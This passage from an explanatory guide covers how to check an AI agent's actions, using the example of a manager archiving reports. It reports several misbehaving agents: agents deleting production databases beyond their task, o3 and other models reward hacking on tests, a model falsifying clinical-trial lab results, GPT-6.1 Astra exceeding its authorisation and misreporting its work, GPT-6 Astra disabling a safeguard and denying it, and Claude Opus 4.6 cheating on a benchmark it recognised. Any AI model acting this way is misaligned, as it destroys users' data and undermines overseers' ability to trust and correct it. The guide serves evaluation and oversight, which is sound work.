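When the manager's agent moves a report to the archive, the tool may return "done". This might mean that the report is in the archive, or only that the archive has accepted the request and will copy the file later. If the agent deletes the original based on that message, the report could be lost.

A list of file names can be just as misleading. In the September case, the deletion also damaged Git, the system that stored the history of the developer's project. Centrum.cz reports that Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could no longer recover the files' contents. An agent that only counted the names would have concluded that the files were safe.

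Tools can also report a failure that hasn't happened. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's interface made the backups look unavailable, according to Abdelwahab, although the company still had copies elsewhere. A customer or an agent that trusted the screen would have given up on data that Railway could restore.

The remedy is to check the result by a different route from the one that produced it. The agent could open the archived reports through the auditors' login, which would also show whether the auditors can read them. To confirm that the files haven't changed, it could compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents that almost always differ if the contents do. Comparing checksums takes seconds for 14 reports but could take hours for a large database. The agent also needs permission to use the second route. Some results can't be confirmed promptly. For example, an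 email server can accept a message straight away and report hours later that delivery failed.

### Changes after the check

A check describes the environment at the moment the agent looked. If the agent lists the reports at 10:00 and moves them at 10:05, a colleague may have saved a new version in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The risk depends on how busy the folder is and how long the agent waits. If changes that matter happen independently at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of at least one during a gap of t hours is

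1 − e^(−rt)

With 12 such changes an hour, a five-minute gap gives a 63 percent chance that the list is out of date, and a one-second gap gives about a 0.3 percent chance. An agent that checks each report just before moving it is much safer than one that checks all 14 at the start, but it makes 14 checks instead of one.

Two other remedies can close the gap completely. The agent can lock the reports while it works, which stops colleagues from editing them. Or it can use a command that moves a report only if nobody has changed it since the check, provided the storage system does the comparison and the move as a single step. This lets colleagues keep editing, but not every system offers such a command, and the agent has to start again whenever the command fails.

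The agent's information about an environment can change too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases. Grigorev forgot to supply the state file, which Terraform uses to record what already exists, so Claude created duplicates. He asked Claude to identify the duplicates, then uploaded the file and expected the cleanup to continue. But the file also described a second website, and Claude used the file to remove everything, including a database with two and a half years of records. Amazon's support team helped restore the data within about a day.

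Claude had identified the duplicates without the state file but used the file for the deletion, so the earlier check no longer applied. After the upload, a new preview of the deletion would have listed the second website. Grigorev now reviews every plan himself and runs any destructive step by hand, which is safer but takes up the time he had hoped to save.

A delay before deletion becomes permanent gives people a chance to recover data when any check fails. Railway now allows 48 hours. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake within that time. The company also pays to store unwanted data for longer, and data it needs to erase at once, such as a customer's private records, stays on its systems for two more days.

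## When an agent understands the instruction and does something else

The manager's agent may correctly restate her request as "move last year's reports to the archive", know that the folder is live, confirm that the archive works, and still delete the reports. Passing these checks is evidence of what the agent understands, but to comply it must also act on that understanding.

### Comparing the answer with the action

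The manager can ask the agent what she wants, watch what it does in a test folder and compare the two.

| What the agent says she wants | What it does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the reports | Archives them | It understands and complies, at least in this folder |
| Delete the reports | Deletes them | It misread the request |
| Archive the reports | Deletes them | It understands the request, but something else determined the action |
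| Delete the reports | Archives them | Its answer is a poor guide to what it does |

The agent could give the right answer and then delete the reports for several reasons, and the manager can look for the actual one by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What she changes | Expected result if she has found the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent thinks its script moves files, but the script deletes them | She tells it what the script does | It stops using the script |
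| It lost the instruction during a long session | She repeats the instruction just before the action | It archives the reports |
| It can't get the archive command to work | She supplies a working command | It archives the reports |
| Its training rewarded something easier to measure, such as an empty folder | She stops scoring it on how empty the folder is | It deletes less often |

The last cause leads to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns rewards for collecting dust, so it tips dirt onto the floor and sweeps it up again. The robot needn't intend to deceive anyone or have any idea what its owner wants. But an LLM can often describe what its user wants, which makes it possible to compare its answer with its actions.

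If the manager asks about the instruction before the work starts, the agent may answer correctly and still forget it by the afternoon. If she asks halfway through, the question reminds the agent of the instruction and may change what it does next. Her harness could avoid this by copying the session at that point and asking the copy. A correct answer would still show only that the agent can recall the instruction when asked. The agent may not have been using the instruction to choose its actions, as with the robots in Jiang and colleagues' study.

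### What o3 answered about its own cheating

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes OpenAI's o3 cheating on tests of programming and AI research. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but returned an answer that the scoring software had already calculated. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" in all ten attempts.

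On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating did match the user's intentions. Those cases look more like misunderstandings, and METR suggests that models may treat some tests as games where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. These answers also make the ten noes more informative, because they show that o3 didn't say no every time METR asked about a plan. But METR asked only after o3 had written its plans, so the answers can't show whether o3 considered the user's intentions while writing them.

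METR also added reminders to the instructions for one optimisation task, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
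| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With so few runs, chance could explain the differences between the rows. Fourteen out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. But if o3 had misread the task, at least one of these reminders should have made a large difference. o3 is also unlikely to have forgotten the reminder, because METR put it at the end of the prompt and counted the plans in o3's first output.

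The cheating was concentrated in certain tasks. METR found it in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and occurred in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR thinks o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks may also have been harder and the harness was different.

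In one RE-Bench task, models often used programming operations that the instructions prohibited. METR left the task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models had learned that breaking such rules is rewarded or had forgotten the rule.

An experiment from July 2026 gives more direct evidence that training can produce this behaviour. According to Rogero, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading software preferred. When the instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew during training.

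The problem has persisted in models newer than o3. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models generally cheat more often.

### Rules that models break and later recognise

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025; results since updated) is the closest match to METR's question with 2026 models. It tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, a clinical trial needed 50 eligible patients but only 30 qualified. Minimax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of the other 25, reasoning that they were probably data entry errors.

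A panel of four LLMs graded the runs. It found no deliberate violations in 80 runs of Claude Opus 4.7 but found them in 62.8 percent of Grok 4.20's runs. The researchers then asked each model to judge its own runs from the records.

| Model | Runs with a deliberate violation | Violations the model itself judged unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 49 | 46 (94%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 31 (89%) |
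| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 | 14 (61%) |
| All 11 models with violations | 298 | 247 (83%) |

These models could usually recognise a violation, so ignorance of the rules can't explain most of the failures. But they judged their actions afterwards, with the full record and instructions to act as a judge. The percentages also cover only the runs in which the panel found a violation, so a model that reported a violation in every one of its runs would score 100 percent. No person checked the panel's verdicts.

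In half the runs, the instructions said the target had to be met ("We must ensure..."), which a model could read as permission to override the rules. The other runs only described the target as important, yet 11 of the 12 models still broke rules in 16 to 56 percent of them.

The setting also had a large effect. Models manipulated data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but only 4.5 percent when preparing a grant renewal that involved almost the same work. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have perceived different risks and levels of accountability. They also found that some agents came to see their job as fixing disappointing results instead of reporting them. Those agents misread the instruction, so not every violation in the table clearly came from an agent that understood what its user wanted.

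*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) offers another explanation. When an agent can't finish its task within the rules, it may recognise a rule, override it and write a justification. The paper contrasts this with reward hacking, where it says a model typically doesn't know it is departing from what people expect. That description fits the cleaning robot better than it fits o3, which recognised that its plan went against the user's intention.

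Agents make such admissions less often unprompted than when asked. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction problems with a hidden flaw. In one type of problem, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data. An agent could raise its public score by looking up their earlier results, but this wouldn't help with the new users or devices in a separate, hidden test. LLM judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking.

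The standard instructions told agents to get the best score, so using the overlap might have seemed reasonable. A second version tested compliance more fairly by telling agents to discard any result that seemed to depend on overlaps or similar flaws. This lowered the average rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent, although GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent.

Both main judges agreed that 681 runs involved reward hacking. In 43 percent of these, the agent named the shortcut in its write-up but presented it as a success. It questioned whether the method was valid in only 17 percent. Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents frequently recognise their own reward hacking. However, naming a shortcut doesn't show that the agent knew it was unwanted.

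The rule changed agents' write-ups more than their behavior. Among comparable runs that cheated, 26.5 percent of write-ups questioned the method with the rule, compared with 9.7 percent without it.

The 17 percent that questioned their methods unprompted and the 83 percent in Li and colleagues' study come from different tasks and mostly different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much asking helps. Still, the manager would do better to ask "Did anything you did go against what I wanted?" than to wait for the agent to mention it. Monitoring software can also look for admissions in the agent's working notes. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes coding agents that write down a conflict between the measure and the goal, then carry on without resolving it. The software would miss agents that cheat without writing such notes.

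### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

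NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect. It was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Training the model to persist may also have taught it to treat limits as obstacles, but OpenAI hasn't said so. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company still planned to investigate the cause.

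These accounts don't say whether the model knew it was going too far. It might have misread the limits, lost track of them during long tasks, or understood them and continued anyway. The reports give no failure rates and don't describe how the test instructions stated the limits. If the instructions didn't state them, the failures would resemble those in AM-Bench, where agents broke rules that nobody had told them. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by asking the model about its limits when it crossed them and testing whether clearer instructions reduced the failures.

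The UK's AI Security Institute gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra clearer instructions about which parts of a simulated environment to focus on, but the model still occasionally attacked targets elsewhere, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026). If that second-hand account is accurate, ambiguity can't fully explain that model's behavior. The test doesn't establish the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior.

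### Explanations after a failure

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it said it had guessed. The model generated that statement afterwards, so it isn't a record of the agent's reasoning at the time. When someone asks an LLM why it did something, it produces a plausible answer from the question and whatever the harness has kept in its context. If the context no longer contains the earlier reasoning, the model has to infer a reason from its actions, much as an outsider would.

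One way to test an agent's explanation is to give the same log and question to a different model. If that model also writes "I guessed", the agent's explanation could still be true, but it may add no evidence beyond what anyone could infer from the log.

An agent can even be wrong about what it did. On 6 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra removed a safeguard during a coding task and denied doing so when asked, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*. A log can show that an agent's statement about an action is false, but there may be no comparable record of why the agent acted.

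Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. METR (2025) reports an experiment on whether this text revealed that models were using clues. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for monitoring software to detect this. Monitoring was more reliable for complex reasoning than for simple reasoning.

The manager should therefore keep the agent's working notes as well as the log of its actions. The notes are more likely to explain a complicated plan to reorganise the archive than a snap decision to delete a folder, which the agent could make without writing anything first. The manager should also check the notes against the facts. In the clinical trial scenario, the agent wrote that it was changing the patients' results to correct data entry errors, but nothing in the records suggested there were any.

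### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it believes it is being tested. METR raises this problem with its own Alzheimer's prompt, whose story was contrived enough for o3 to see through. METR therefore can't rule out that o3 would have behaved better if it had believed that patients would benefit.

Models sometimes work out that they are being tested. Rogero describes Anthropic's March 2026 analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. In 18 separate runs, the model tried to recover the answers to the test, and it succeeded in two. In some runs, it had first worked out which test it was taking. The 18 runs include only attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how often the model suspected a test, since it could have suspected one and still answered honestly.

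Here the suspicion led to worse behaviour, but it could also make an agent more careful. Suppose the manager's agent ruins one folder in 20 during real work, but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If s is the share of trials in which it suspects one and f is its failure rate in real work, then

failure rate in the test = (1 − s) × f

If the agent suspects a test 90 percent of the time, its failure rate in the test is 0.5 percent. It would pass 60 trials without a failure about 74 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent if it never suspected a test. The 3/n rule can't correct for this.

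Counting how often an agent mentions being tested doesn't solve the problem. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model might be worse at recognising tests, or it might recognise them as often but mention it less.

The manager can make her test harder to spot by using copies of real reports and her usual wording, and by avoiding folder names such as "test". She can also compare the results with logs of the agent's ordinary work. If the agent always archives reports during the test but sometimes deletes them in ordinary work, the test results don't reliably predict its everyday behaviour, even if it never mentioned a test.
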